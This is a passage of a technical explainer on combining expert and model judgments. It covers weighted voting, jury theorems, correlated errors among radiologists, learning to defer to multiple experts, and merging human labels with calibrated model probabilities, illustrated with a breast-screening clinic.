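Log-odds weights and the Dawid–Skene method both assume that experts' errors are independent once the true label is fixed. If B and C make the same mistakes, their frequent agreement makes them both look accurate, so Dawid–Skene can give them more influence when they deserve less. Passonneau and Carpenter describe a project in which annotators marking names in text missed the same hard-to-spot names, which raised their agreement without making them more accurate.

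Shapley and Grofman suggest dividing the experts into groups that share errors, finding the best rule within each group, and then treating each group as a single voter. If B and C always err on the same images of dense tissue, the clinic would count them as one reader with a weight of 1.39. A's weight of 2.20 is larger, so A would decide and the error rate would be 10%, compared with 20% for a majority vote.

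Sometimes no set of weights gives the best decision. In another of Shapley and Grofman's examples, one of three voters is always wrong, nobody knows which, and the other two are each right 90% of the time. A unanimous answer must then be wrong. The best rule follows a two-to-one majority but chooses the opposite of a unanimous vote, and is right 82% of the time, compared with 81% for an ordinary majority. Real committees are unlikely to behave like this, but the example shows that the best rule depends on how people's errors overlap as well as how often each person is wrong.

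Better weights can't fully make up for shared errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine language models, mostly on whether one sentence follows from another, and compared the panel's accuracy with a simulation in which the same models made their errors independently. Weighting the models by accuracy and using Dawid–Skene each closed at most 11% of the gap, even with access to the correct answers. Neither method accounts for overlap between the models' errors, but Kohli cites one by Zhao and colleagues that does, and it reduced aggregation errors by up to 25%.

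*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that the right correction depends on whether the whole panel shares errors or only a small group within it does. The paper therefore uses a small set of cases with trusted answers to choose between a majority vote and more specialised rules. The clinic could do the same with images whose labels it has confirmed. This would protect it from adopting a complicated rule that does worse than a majority vote.

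### Weights that depend on the case

The clinic's weights were different for calcium deposits and scars only because someone had already sorted the images into kinds. The system that Keswani and colleagues built learns to adjust the weights without any such sorting. A neural network, which they call the *deferrer*, looks at the case and gives every expert a weight between 0 and 1. The classifier counts as one more expert. For two labels, the system merges the answers as follows:

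$$s = \sum_j d_j(x)\,m_j, \qquad P(\text{recall}) = \frac{e^{s}}{e^{s}+e^{1-s}}$$

Here $d_j(x)$ is expert $j$'s weight on case $x$, and $m_j$ is 1 if the expert says "recall" and 0 if the expert says "clear". The classifier contributes its estimated probability instead of a 0 or 1. The second expression is a version of the *logistic function*, which turns any score into a number between 0 and 1. The result is above 50% when $s$ is above 0.5.

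For an image with calcium deposits, the deferrer might give the model a weight of 0.1, A and C 0.15 each, and B 0.6. If B is the only reader to say "recall" and the model's estimate is 30%, then $s$ is 0.63 and the merged probability is 56%, so the clinic recalls the person. If B is the only reader to say "clear" and the model's estimate is 70%, then $s$ is 0.37 and the merged probability is 44%, so the clinic follows B again and does not recall the person.

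These outputs aren't reliable probabilities. The weights can't be negative, so $s$ can't fall below 0 and the merged probability of "recall" can't fall below 27%, even if every expert says "clear". The version for more than two labels avoids this floor by comparing the total weight behind each label.

During training, the system has the true label and every available expert's answer. Training raises the weights of the experts who said "recall" when the true label is "recall", and lowers them when it is "clear". The changes are larger when the merged answer was further from the true label. Since the deferrer calculates weights from the features of the case, it can learn to give more weight to B on calcium deposits and to C on scars.

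The classifier learns at the same time. If it were trained first, it would be fitted to every case, including those that the experts will end up deciding. In the three-cluster test described earlier, fitting all three clusters would spoil the classifier's performance on the one it could learn. Joint training lets it specialize in that cluster. In some tests, Keswani and colleagues also gave the classifier a head start, because a classifier that begins by guessing would quickly lose its weight, and training would then do little to improve it.

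The system has two safeguards for larger pools of experts. A penalty on the experts' weights favors relying on the classifier when possible. During training, the system also leaves out each expert's answer at random, 20% of the time in the main test, so that it doesn't come to depend on one or two people.

### Asking only some of the experts

The full system may need an answer from every expert on every case, which would be expensive with a pool of 20. In the *sparse* variant, the system draws *k* experts at random, with chances proportional to their weights, and averages their answers. It can draw the same expert more than once. Drawing a single expert this way lowered accuracy to 91% in the three-cluster test. Always choosing the expert with the largest weight would have avoided most of the errors, because the classifier usually had the largest weight on the cases it could handle.

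Drawing only five of the 20 simulated experts worked much better. The experts had to detect offensive language in about 25,000 Twitter posts, some of them in African-American English. Fifteen experts were less accurate on posts in that dialect, and the other five were less accurate on the remaining posts. Each expert's accuracy was between 60% and 100% on the group they judged better, and between 60% and that figure on the other group.

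Keswani and colleagues also tried two training methods meant to treat the dialects more equally. *Balanced* training gives both dialects the same total importance, however many posts each has. *Minimax* training tries to reduce the error on whichever dialect the system handles worse.

| Who decides | All posts | African-American English | Other posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 89% | 96% | 86% |
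| Random committee of five | 84% | 85% | 83% |
| Joint system, all experts | 92% | 97% | 89% |
| Joint system, five drawn experts | 92% | 96% | 90% |
| Balanced system, all experts | 94% | 98% | 92% |
| Minimax system, all experts | 98% | 97% | 98% |
| Minimax system, five drawn experts | 98% | 98% | 97% |
| The same most accurate experts every time | 96% | 95% | 97% |

Fairness rules often reduce overall accuracy, because they give training a second goal. Here the minimax form was more accurate overall, which suggests that ordinary training had failed to find the best weights. The fixed committee in the last row, which ignored the content of the posts, also beat the ordinary joint system, and the small difference between it and the minimax system could be chance. In this test, the main practical advantage of case-by-case weights was spreading the work over more experts.

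The simulated experts also made their errors independently, which is ideal for a committee. Real crowdworkers were harder to combine. Keswani and colleagues had 170 people label 1,471 posts, with about ten people per post. Workers were right 77% of the time on average, but individual accuracy ranged from 38% to 98%. The joint system reached 85%, compared with 78% for the classifier alone, and neither fairness rule improved on that.

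A plain majority vote of the roughly ten people who had labelled each post was right about 87% of the time. That figure covers the whole collection, while the joint system's covers only posts left out of its training, so the two aren't exactly comparable. Still, the learned weights had no visible advantage over counting votes. Most workers had labelled only 50 to 100 posts, which is little evidence for learning what each of them is good at.

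The sparse variant did worse still. It needed to draw about 60 experts to match the classifier, and it is unclear how many useful opinions they provided, since only about ten of the 170 workers had labelled any given post. There was too little data on each person for the system to learn which few to ask.

### Biases that cancel and biases that add up

The two fairness rules may have made little difference to the crowdworkers because their biases pointed in different directions. Of the 170 workers, 92 were more accurate on posts not written in African-American English, by an average of 8.5 percentage points, and 75 were more accurate on posts in that dialect, by an average of 7.1 points. A committee drawn from both groups reduces the effect of each bias, because correct answers from one group offset mistakes from the other.

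If all the experts share a bias, voting can make it worse. Suppose each reader wrongly recalls 40% of healthy people with hard-to-read images in one group and 60% in another. With three independent readers, a majority vote wrongly recalls 35% of the first group and 65% of the second. With nine readers, the figures are 27% and 73%. The gap grows from 20 points to 30 and then to 47, because whichever answer each reader gives more than half the time becomes even more frequent under a majority vote.

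Singer, Gruffaz and colleagues (2026) analyse this effect in *Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints*. They measure bias as the gap between two groups in the share of cases labelled positive. For small crowds, they prove an upper limit on the majority vote's gap, which grows roughly with the square root of the crowd's size when the members' biases align. In large crowds with enough reliable members, the vote's gap instead approaches the gap in the true labels. The readers of the hard images above don't meet that condition, because each is wrong on most of the hard images from the second group.

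Singer and colleagues correct the merged answers by using a different threshold for each group, chosen to keep the gap between the two groups' rates of positive labels below a set limit. This doesn't require true labels, but it assumes that the rates should be similar. In cancer screening, that assumption would be wrong if the disease were more common in one group, and the clinic would have to miss cancers or recall healthy people to even out the rates.

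Better weights help only if some experts are less biased than others and the system can identify them. Keswani and colleagues could do this because their training data included labels they treated as true. Dawid–Skene uses no such labels, so if all three readers wrongly recall the same images, it treats their agreement as evidence that the recalls were correct and rates the readers as accurate. The clinic would need evidence from outside the committee, such as biopsy results, to discover the mistake.

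## When does a vote beat the best single expert?

The usual argument for asking several people comes from the *jury theorem*, which the French mathematician Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. It applies to a group choosing between two options, one of which is correct. It assumes that each member has the same probability of being right, that this probability is above 50%, and that the members' errors are independent. Under these assumptions, a majority vote becomes more accurate as an odd-sized group grows, and its accuracy approaches 100% (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Jury Theorems*, 2021). If each member is right 80% of the time, a majority vote of three is right 89.6% of the time, a vote of five 94.2% and a vote of nine 98.0%.

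Because the theorem makes every member equally good, it can't tell the clinic whether to prefer a vote to its best reader. With three readers and two labels, though, the comparison is simple. The vote differs from A's answer only when B and C both disagree with A. Sometimes they correct a mistake that way, and sometimes they overturn a right answer:

$$P(\text{vote right}) - P(\text{A right}) = P(\text{A wrong, B and C right}) - P(\text{A right, B and C wrong})$$

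This equation holds whether or not the readers' errors are independent.

### Four committees

The table compares a majority vote with one well-chosen reader in four invented cases. Ties are broken at random.

| Case | Readers | One well-chosen reader | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal readers | Three, each right 80% of the time, with independent errors | 80% | 89.6% |
| Unequal readers | One right 90% of the time and two right 60%, with independent errors | 90% | 79.2% |
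| Specialists | Two, each always right on one half of the images and guessing on the other half | 100% | 75% |
| Partly shared errors | Three, each right 80% of the time, who answer as one reader on a random half of the images | 80% | 84.8% |

When the three readers are equally accurate, B and C correct A on 12.8% of images and wrongly overturn A on 3.2%, for a net gain of 9.6 points. When their accuracy is unequal, B and C correct A on 3.6% and wrongly overturn A on 14.4%. If the best reader is right 90% of the time and votes with two colleagues who are as accurate as each other and make independent errors, the vote beats the best reader only when each colleague is right more than 75% of the time. If the best reader is right 99% of the time, each colleague must be right more than about 91% of the time.

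The log-odds weights from the previous section prevent this mistake, because the strong reader's weight of 2.20 exceeds the combined weight of the other two, who have 0.41 each. If errors are independent, a majority vote of three readers beats the best reader exactly when the other two have a combined weight greater than the best reader's.

A group's average accuracy is a poor guide to whether a majority vote will beat its best reader. Suppose three groups each have three readers who err independently and average 80% accuracy. In the first group, every reader is right 80% of the time, and the vote reaches 89.6%, almost 10 points better than any one of them. In the second, the readers' accuracies are 90%, 75% and 75%, and the vote only matches the best reader at 90%. In the third, they are 100%, 70% and 70%, and the vote reaches 91%, but the best reader is always right. Across the three groups,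 the vote's accuracy rises by only 1.4 points, while the best reader's rises by 20.

Owen, Grofman and Feld proved a version of Condorcet's theorem for voters of unequal competence. If their errors are independent and their average competence stays above 50%, a majority vote becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows. Small groups can depart from this pattern. In one of their examples, three voters are each right 80% of the time and two are always wrong. Average competence is 48%, yet the majority is right 51.2% of the time, because the three good voters win when all three are right. The theorem compares the group with its average member, but if a clinic can identify its best reader, the vote has to beat that reader.

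The specialists' case is different because neither reader is better overall. Each is right 75% of the time, and they never err on the same image. But when they disagree, a vote that counts them equally is tied and has to be settled at random. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, point out that two voters with random tie-breaks always score the average of their accuracies, whatever the correlation between their errors. A committee of two that uses this rule can therefore never beat its better member.

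Adding a third reader improves the vote, but not enough to match a router that always recognises which half an image belongs to, which is right 100% of the time. If the third reader is right 80% of the time on both halves and errs independently of the two specialists, the vote is wrong only when the guessing specialist and the third reader are both wrong, so its accuracy is 90%. A router that picks the right specialist with probability $q$ has an accuracy of $0.5 + 0.5q$, so it beats the pair's vote when $q$ is above 0.5 and the trio's vote when $q$ is above 0.8.

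In the last case, the three readers are effectively a single reader half the time, which halves the gain from voting, from 9.6 points to 4.8. The correlation between any two readers' errors is 0.5, where 0 means independence and 1 means they always err together.

A vote is most likely to beat the best single expert when the experts are about equally competent, their errors are weakly correlated, and they have few specialities that a router could detect in advance. Unequal competence or detectable specialities can make the vote worse than one well-chosen expert. Shared errors may only shrink the vote's advantage, though some patterns of shared errors can harm it more.

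### Why readers who never confer still err together

Readers who work in separate rooms can't influence each other, but their errors may still be correlated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists common causes that push voters towards the same answer, including shared evidence, shared training and distractions such as noise. The clinic's readers all look at the same image, so if dense tissue hides a tumour from A, it probably hides it from B too.

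One response is to assume that readers' errors are independent only among images that are alike in every respect that affects the readers. This is more plausible, but some groups of such images will be misleading, and most readers will get them wrong. Condorcet's theorem requires readers to be right more than half the time, and voting lowers accuracy in groups where they aren't.

A later jury theorem by Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann allows for images that mislead most readers, provided that each level of competence above 50% is at least as common as the level equally far below it. Suppose each reader is right 90% of the time on seven images in eight and 10% of the time on the rest, with independent errors within each kind. One reader is then right 80% of the time overall, a vote of three 85.4% and a vote of five 86.9%. No group can exceed 87.5%, because a large group is almost always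 wrong about the misleading images.

Another common model has an *opinion leader*, whose answer each of the other voters copies with some probability $\pi$. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) gives a condition under which a large group still approaches certainty:

$$\pi < \frac{\Delta p}{1+\Delta p}$$

Here $\Delta p$ is the probability that a voter who doesn't copy chooses the right answer, minus the probability that they choose the wrong one. If voters who don't copy are right 80% of the time, $\Delta p$ is 0.6 and the limit on copying is 37.5%. If voters copy the leader more often than that, a very large committee is right only when its leader is.

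No single correlation describes such a group, because each follower's errors correlate more strongly with the leader's than with another follower's. Even when every pair has the same correlation, that number doesn't determine how accurate the vote is. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) reviews this theory and describes a method for finding the highest and lowest majority accuracy possible for a given competence and correlation. The range is easy to work out for three readers who are each right 80% of the time.

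| Correlation between each pair | Lowest possible accuracy of the vote | Highest possible accuracy of the vote |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88% | 96% |
| 0.5 | 72% | 88% |

The 72% arises if all three readers are right on 72% of images, exactly one is right on 24%, and none is right on 4%. Each reader is still right 80% of the time, and each pair has a correlation of 0.5, the same as in the fourth case above. But whenever the readers disagree, the majority is wrong, so the vote does worse than any reader alone. The clinic can't rule this out from pairs of readings. It would need images that all three have read.

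Voting is more promising in large groups. Krishna Ladha showed in 1992 that a majority can outperform the average voter even when votes are correlated, if the overall correlation is low enough given the group's competence. Negative correlation between subgroups can help, because one subgroup is then more likely to be right where another is wrong.

A rough rule converts correlated readers into a smaller number of independent ones. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) uses this version, in which $N$ is the number of voters and $\rho$ the correlation between any two:

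$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

At a correlation of 0.5, three readers count as 1.5 independent ones and nine count as 1.8. The clinic can never get the equivalent of more than two independent readers, however many it hires. The rule gives only an approximate accuracy because it compares how much the number of correct votes varies. For the fourth case, the paper's formula predicts an accuracy of 82.1%, but the true accuracy is 84.8%.

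### How far human experts' errors overlap

Agreement alone doesn't show how much experts' errors overlap, because good experts often agree even when their errors are unrelated. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) gives the example of two independent observers who are each right 95% of the time. They agree on 90.5% of cases because both are usually right.

*Beyond accuracy* (2020) removes this effect with Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic for agreement:

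$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{agreement expected by chance}}{1 - \text{agreement expected by chance}}$$

Two observers agree here when both are right or both are wrong. A kappa of 0 means that their errors overlap no more than expected by chance. If the observers are equally accurate, kappa equals the correlation between their errors.

Breast cancer screening provides some of the largest collections of double readings. *Modeling Radiologists' Assessments to Explore Pairing Strategies for Optimized Double Reading* (Gommers, Abbey and colleagues, 2024) used about 3.2 million examinations from England, Sweden and Norway, each read by two people. It reports how many cancers a single reader flagged on average and how many at least one member of a pair flagged. The correlations in the last row below follow from these figures.

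| | England | Sweden | Norway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers that one reader missed | 21.8% | 37.0% | 29.8% |
| Cancers that both would miss if errors were independent | 4.8% | 13.7% | 8.9% |
| Cancers that both missed | 17.0% | 29.7% | 18.4% |
| Approximate correlation between misses | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.46 |

In England, the two readers missed the same cancer more than three times as often as independent readers would have. Their false alarms also overlapped. The average reader flagged 4.1% of healthy women, and both readers flagged about 2.7% of them. Independent readers would both have flagged less than 0.2%.

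These figures are rough because they come from averages over many readers and pairs. The misses also include cancers that doctors diagnosed between two screening rounds. Some of those may have been invisible on the earlier image, which raises the correlation because every reader would have missed them. A clinic deciding whether to add readers should still include these cancers, since more readers would not have found them either. At a correlation of 0.72, under the rule for effective numbers, even unlimited readers are worth only 1.4 independent ones.

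*Inter-observer variability in mammography screening*, an older comparison of eight radiologists, supports the same conclusion. One reader found 63.9% of cancers on average, and two readers who settled disagreements by discussion would have found 68.6%. If the two readers' misses had been independent, at least one of them would have flagged about 87%. The discussions explain little of the gap between 68.6% and 87%, since the paper mentions only one cancer that the first reader had flagged and the pair then dismissed.

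A vote can still be useful with this much overlap. In *Collective Intelligence Meets Medical Decision-Making*, Wolf, Krause and colleagues (2015) found that pooling several radiologists' separate readings of a mammogram gave better decisions than the best radiologist alone.

The overlap may also be smaller in other fields. In *Wisdom or Madness*, Cooke (2025) compared experts' numerical forecasts with what later happened. The accuracy of one expert's central estimates was only modestly related to the accuracy of the others'. Whether the truth fell inside one expert's 90% range was much less related to whether it fell inside another's. Cooke also found that agreement among experts did not predict how well their panel would perform, so unanimity alone is not a sign that a clinic has a good committee.

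### A limit on combining calibrated opinions

So far the readers have given only labels. They could also say how sure they are, but Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) proved in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* that even honest probabilities aren't enough for the clinic to know whom to believe.

Their theorem covers decisions between two labels by two or more agents, human or machine. Each agent is *calibrated*, so that among the images to which a reader gives an 80% chance of needing a recall, 80% do need one. A fixed rule sees only the agents' probabilities and turns them into one label. Peng and colleagues call the rule *reliable* if, in every possible situation, it is right at least as often as the least accurate agent. The theorem says that a reliable rule must always follow the same agent, except when another agent is completely certain. (It may also choose either label,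 consistently, when that agent is at exactly 50%.)

Averaging the probabilities, taking a majority vote and following the most confident agent all fail this test. The following 32 images, constructed using the proof's method, show how averaging fails.

| Number of images | True label | A's probability of "recall" | B's probability of "recall" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Clear | 80% | 25% | 52.5% |
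| 12 | Recall | 80% | 100% | 90% |
| 1 | Recall | 100% | 25% | 62.5% |
| 3 | Clear | 25% | 80% | 52.5% |
| 12 | Recall | 100% | 80% | 90% |
| 1 | Recall | 25% | 100% | 62.5% |

Both readers are calibrated. For example, 12 of the 15 images that A rates at 80% need a recall. Each reader alone is wrong on 4 of the 32 images (87.5% accuracy). The average of their probabilities is above 50% on every image, so the clinic recalls everyone and is wrong on 6 (81.25% accuracy). Following the more confident reader leads to the same six mistakes.

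A's 80% is calibrated only on average. When one reader says 80% and the other says 25%, the image never needs a recall, whichever reader gave the higher number. If the clinic had kept past images with both readers' probabilities and the true labels, it could have learned to clear these images and got all 32 right. No rule fixed in advance could get such images right in every clinic, because in another clinic images with the same two probabilities might always need a recall.

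The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee that combining opinions will work, but averaging may still work well in most real settings. The limit doesn't apply to Condorcet's theorem, which assumes that the experts' votes are independent, or to learning to defer, which uses past cases to learn which expert is right on which kinds of case. A router also uses the image itself, which the rules subject to the limit can't do.

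Peng and colleagues suggest applying the exception for certainty by letting one agent decide and another override only obvious mistakes. The exception also solves the specialists' case above if each specialist knows which half of the images they have mastered. A calibrated specialist would say 0% or 100% on those images and 50% on the rest, so the clinic could always follow whoever is certain. Near certainty isn't enough, because a 95% prediction can still be wrong every time another agent disagrees with it.

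The theorem covers only rules that don't use chance. A rule that picks one of the two readers by coin toss scores the average of their accuracies, so it never does worse than the less accurate reader. The theorem also assumes that performance is measured by counting right and wrong labels. If the clinic instead scored the probabilities by their squared distance from the truth, averaging them would never do worse than the worse reader. Peng and colleagues leave open whether the theorem extends to more than two labels.

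*Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) derived conditions on how a person's and a model's errors must relate for the pair to outperform either alone. On several collections of real forecasts, current models didn't naturally meet these conditions, and prompts meant to make the models err on different cases helped little.

### Simulated experts and the errors they share

Few public datasets contain many experts' answers to the same cases, so researchers often simulate the experts. In doing so, they decide how much the experts' errors overlap, often without saying so, and that choice can determine whether routing or combining performs better.

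A common way to simulate experts is to start from the true labels and add random mistakes. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) explains that the mistakes in such simulations either ignore the case or depend on only one feature, such as its class. A real reader's mistakes also depend on how hard the image is. If the simulation draws each expert's mistakes separately, no image is hard for everyone, and a committee performs better than it would in a real clinic.

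In the English screening data, a single reader found 78.2% of cancers. In a simulation where three such readers made independent errors, their majority vote would find 87.8%, a gain of 9.6 points. If their errors were instead shared as in the fourth case, but with the correlation of 0.72 found in England, the vote would find 80.9%, a gain of only 2.7 points. Assuming independent errors would therefore overstate the benefit of voting more than threefold.

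Other simulations favour routing. In one experiment in *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025), the first of three experts always chose a label from the first 30% of classes, the second from the next 30% and the third from the remaining 40%. Each was always right when the true label lay in their own range, so a perfect router would never err. A vote would be right only a third of the time, because the three experts never give the same answer and the tie would have to be broken at random. The experiment fairly tests whether a router can find specialists, but it can't show that routing is better than voting.

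Some researchers train a second model to imitate an expert, which makes the imitation's errors depend on the case. But according to *FiFAR* (2023), a fraud detection dataset for learning to defer, if the imitation and the system's classifier are the same kind of model, the two may share biases and agree more than a real expert and the classifier would. The imitation then adds less, whether the system defers to it or merges the two answers.

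Both papers recommend making the chance of a mistake depend on the features of the case. This is more realistic, but it doesn't guarantee the right amount of overlap, which has to be estimated from data. Gommers and colleagues' mammogram model shows one way to estimate it. The model gives each image a random difficulty shared by all readers and each reader a personal tendency to flag images. The sum of the two determines that reader's chance of flagging the image. The researchers couldn't tell how much difficulty varied from readers' individual error rates, so they also fitted the model to how often pairs of readers disagreed.

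For England, randomly paired readers in this simulation flagged 85.4% of cancers between them, compared with 83.0% for the real pairs. Independent readers with the same average miss rate would have flagged about 95%.

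## Should an expert's answer replace the model's or be merged with it?

In standard routing, the system throws away the classifier's output once it has an expert's answer. *Complementing* merges the two instead. The consultation fee is the same either way, so using the classifier's output adds almost no cost.

Suppose a model that sorts photographs of animals gives one photograph a 50% chance of showing a cat, 45% a dog and 5% a wolf. The system consults a person, who answers "wolf". This person often mistakes dogs for wolves but almost never mistakes cats for them. A router has to choose either the model's answer, "cat", or the person's, "wolf", but combining the two opinions suggests that the animal is a dog.

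### Multiplying the two opinions

Kerrigan, Smyth and Steyvers (2021), in *Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration*, worked out a simple way to merge one person's label with one model's probabilities. If $h$ is the person's answer and $m$ the model's output, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(y=j \mid h, m) \propto P(h \mid y=j, m)\;P(y=j \mid m)$$

Two assumptions make this usable. If the person's and the model's errors are independent given the true label, $m$ drops out of the first factor, which becomes an entry in the person's confusion matrix. If the model is calibrated, the second factor is simply its probability for label $j$. Let $\varphi_{ij}$ be the chance that the person answers $i$ when the true label is $j$. Rescaling the products so that they add up to one gives

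$$P(y=j \mid h=i, m) = \frac{\varphi_{ij}\,m_j}{\sum_k \varphi_{ik}\,m_k}$$

In other words, the system takes the column of the confusion matrix for the answer it received, multiplies each entry by the model's probability for that label, and rescales. For the photograph, with invented figures for the person:

| True label | Model's probability | Chance that this person says "wolf" | Product | Merged probability |
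|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 50% | 1% | 0.005 | 4% |
| Dog | 45% | 20% | 0.090 | 67% |
| Wolf | 5% | 80% | 0.040 | 30% |

Neural networks tend to be overconfident, so Kerrigan and colleagues first adjust the model's probabilities with a single number that makes them less extreme. In one of their examples, a person mistook a bear for a dog. The model gave "bear" a probability of 86%, which fell to 78% after the adjustment and to 74% after merging with the person's answer, so the combined system still answered correctly.

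To show why calibration matters, Kerrigan and colleagues changed a model's confidence without changing its labels. When they made it overconfident, the merged error rate moved towards the model's, because the person could rarely change the result. When they made it underconfident, the error rate moved towards the person's. The calibrated version beat both. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (2025) also lists calibration as one of two conditions for a team to outperform each of its members.

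On CIFAR-10, one model was wrong on 6.10% of images and people on 4.62%, but the merged answers were wrong on only 2.85%. On distorted ImageNet photographs in 16 classes, the error rates were 11.1% for the model, 9.99% for people and 6.62% for the merged answers. Ten images with known labels were enough to learn a combination that beat both the model and people, because the method starts by assuming that they are about equally accurate. Merging didn't help on CIFAR-10 when it used only the model's labels and not its probabilities.

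These tests compared merging with the person alone and the model alone, but not with a router that chooses between them.

### Why two labels leave less to gain

In the screening clinic, where each image gets one of two labels, the system can sensibly either follow a reader's label or ignore it. Asking the reader is useful only if the system would follow whichever label the reader gives, and in that case merging gives the same decision as deferring. So when one reader gives only a label, a router given the reader's competence on each image is as accurate as the merging rule.

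For example, suppose reader A is right on 90% of dense-tissue images, whichever label is true, and makes errors independently of the model. The merged decision then follows A when the model is less than 90% sure and follows the model otherwise, which is the same as the optimal routing rule.

Merging still gives the clinic a better probability. If the model gives an image an 80% chance of needing a recall, a "recall" from A raises it to 97% and a "clear" lowers it to 31%. The clinic could use these figures to decide whether to ask a second reader. Merging can also improve the decision itself when there are more than two labels, when several readers answer, or when a reader reports how sure they are.

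### A second person or a model?

If the clinic already has one reader's opinion, it could add either another reader's or the model's. *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2022) compared pairs of people, pairs of neural networks and mixed pairs on 4,800 distorted photographs. The 145 participants sorted the photographs into 16 classes and rated their confidence as low, medium or high, and five kinds of network sorted the same photographs. For each pair, the study estimated the correlation between the underlying scores behind the two members' answers. It was about 0.7 for two people and between 0.65 and 0.75 for two networks, but only about 0.4 for a person and a network.

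Because of this lower correlation, a person could gain more from a network that was less accurate than they were than from a second person. Similarly, a network could gain more from a less accurate person than from another network. But the two members couldn't be too far apart in accuracy. Steyvers and colleagues derived a strength $r$ for each pair, and the pair with the larger $r$ is more accurate:

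$$r_{HH} = s_H\sqrt{\frac{2}{1+\rho_{HH}}}, \qquad r_{HM} = \sqrt{\frac{s_H^2+s_M^2-2\rho_{HM}\,s_H s_M}{1-\rho_{HM}^2}}$$

Here $s_H$ and $s_M$ measure how clearly the person and the model separate the right label from the wrong ones, and $\rho$ is the correlation between the two members' scores. The formulas for two models and for two people have the same form.

Suppose there are two labels, one person is right 80% of the time, and the correlation is 0.4 between a person and a model and 0.7 between two people or two models. If both members of a pair share their full scores, adding an equally accurate second person raises accuracy to 81.9%, while adding an equally accurate model raises it to 84.3%. The mixed pair beats two people only if the model is right more than about 75% of the time, and it beats two models only if the model is right less than about 86% of the time. In the experiments,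 too, a mixed pair that included the old network AlexNet didn't always beat two people.

*Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2023) points out that many studies set an easier test, showing only that people do better with advice from a model that is more accurate than they are. People could get that benefit by always following the model, so it is unclear why they should be involved at all, unless there are legal or ethical reasons.

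Steyvers and colleagues also measured how much each kind of information contributed. On the most distorted photographs, merging only the two labels gave 63.6% accuracy. Adding the model's probabilities raised it to 70.7%, and then adding people's confidence ratings and a correction for the mistakes typical of each class raised it to 74.8%. The model's probabilities helped most, probably because the model scores all 16 labels while a person gives a confidence rating only for the one they chose.

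### Deferring on some cases and merging on others

*Coverage-Constrained Human-AI Cooperation with Multiple Experts* (Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues, AAAI 2026) describes CL2DC, a system that chooses for each case whether to use the model alone, defer to a particular expert, or merge that expert's answer with the model's. With the clinic's three readers, it would have seven options. One neural network gives each option a probability, and the system picks the most probable one. If that option is a merger, a second network takes the model's probabilities, the expert's label and the expert's identity, and produces the final probabilities. This network learns from examples how to combine them, so it doesn't have to assume that the model's and the expert's errors are independent.

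Training minimises the average error of all the options, weighted by their probabilities. On its own, this would lead the system to consult an expert on almost every case, because experts are usually more accurate than the model. Zhang and colleagues therefore set a target $\varepsilon$ for *coverage*, the share of cases that the model handles alone, and add a penalty when the system falls short:

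$$\left[\max\left(0,\; \varepsilon - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_{\text{model}}(x_i)\right)\right]^2$$

Here $g_{\text{model}}(x_i)$ is the probability of using the model alone on case $i$. If the target is 40% and the average is 30%, the penalty is 0.01, multiplied by a weight that grows during training. Many earlier systems reached a target only afterwards, by ranking all the test cases and passing the highest-ranked ones to experts. A clinic couldn't do this if it had to decide on each image as it arrived.

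Zhang and colleagues trained the system for several coverage targets and plotted accuracy against coverage. The area under this curve is roughly the average accuracy across coverage levels from 0% to 100%. The table uses figures from the paper's 2024 version, in which Zhang and colleagues also tested Verma and colleagues' router with the same coverage penalty.

| Test | Experts | Verma and colleagues' router | CL2DC |
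|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 3 simulated | 78.8 | 88.9 |
| HAM10000, skin lesions | 2 simulated | 89.6 | 91.5 |
| Galaxy Zoo | 2 simulated | 92.4 | 93.6 |
| Chaoyang, colon tissue | 2 pathologists (88% and 91% accurate) | 83.0 | 84.8 |
| Chaoyang, colon tissue | 3 pathologists (adding one who is 99% accurate) | 87.9 | 88.9 |
| Chest X-rays, airspace opacity | 3 readers (80% to 94% accurate) | 90.1 | 91.5 |
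| MiceBone, microscope images | 8 annotators (84% to 86% accurate) | 82.3 | 85.3 |

CL2DC also did better than four other systems, including LECODU, which can merge several experts' answers but picks the experts at random. With real experts, CL2DC's advantage over the router was between 1 and 3 points. Its 10-point advantage on CIFAR-100 is partly due to how the experts were simulated. Each simulated expert was right on about a third of the broad categories and wrong half the time on the rest, but even its wrong answers were in the right category. Every answer therefore identified the right category, and only a system that merges answers could use that information when the answer was wrong.

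The paper also tested CL2DC with either merging or deferral removed. Removing merging lowered the score by 1.2 points on both Galaxy Zoo and MiceBone, while removing deferral lowered it by 0.8 points on both. The system did better with deferral as a separate option, even though the merging network could in principle learn to copy the expert. On MiceBone, when the model handled more than 60% of cases alone, a version that could only defer beat one that could only merge.

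CL2DC trains on consensus labels instead of true labels. Another program derives the consensus labels from the experts' answers and the classifier's predictions. This suits medical datasets where nobody knows the final diagnosis, but like Dawid–Skene, CL2DC is weak when most of the experts make the same mistake.

### Choosing several people to merge with the model

The multiplication rule extends easily to several people. The system multiplies the model's probability for each label by one confusion-matrix entry per person, so the harder problem is deciding whom to ask. PLACO, the system that Mallela and colleagues built, predicts each person's answer before paying for it:

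$$P(\text{person says } l) = \sum_j \varphi_{lj}\,m_j$$

Adding the products in the table gives a 13.5% chance that the person will say "wolf" for the photograph above. PLACO predicts that each person will give their most likely answer. It then calculates a value for each person from two figures: the chance of that answer given the label PLACO presumes to be true, and the person's lowest accuracy on any label.

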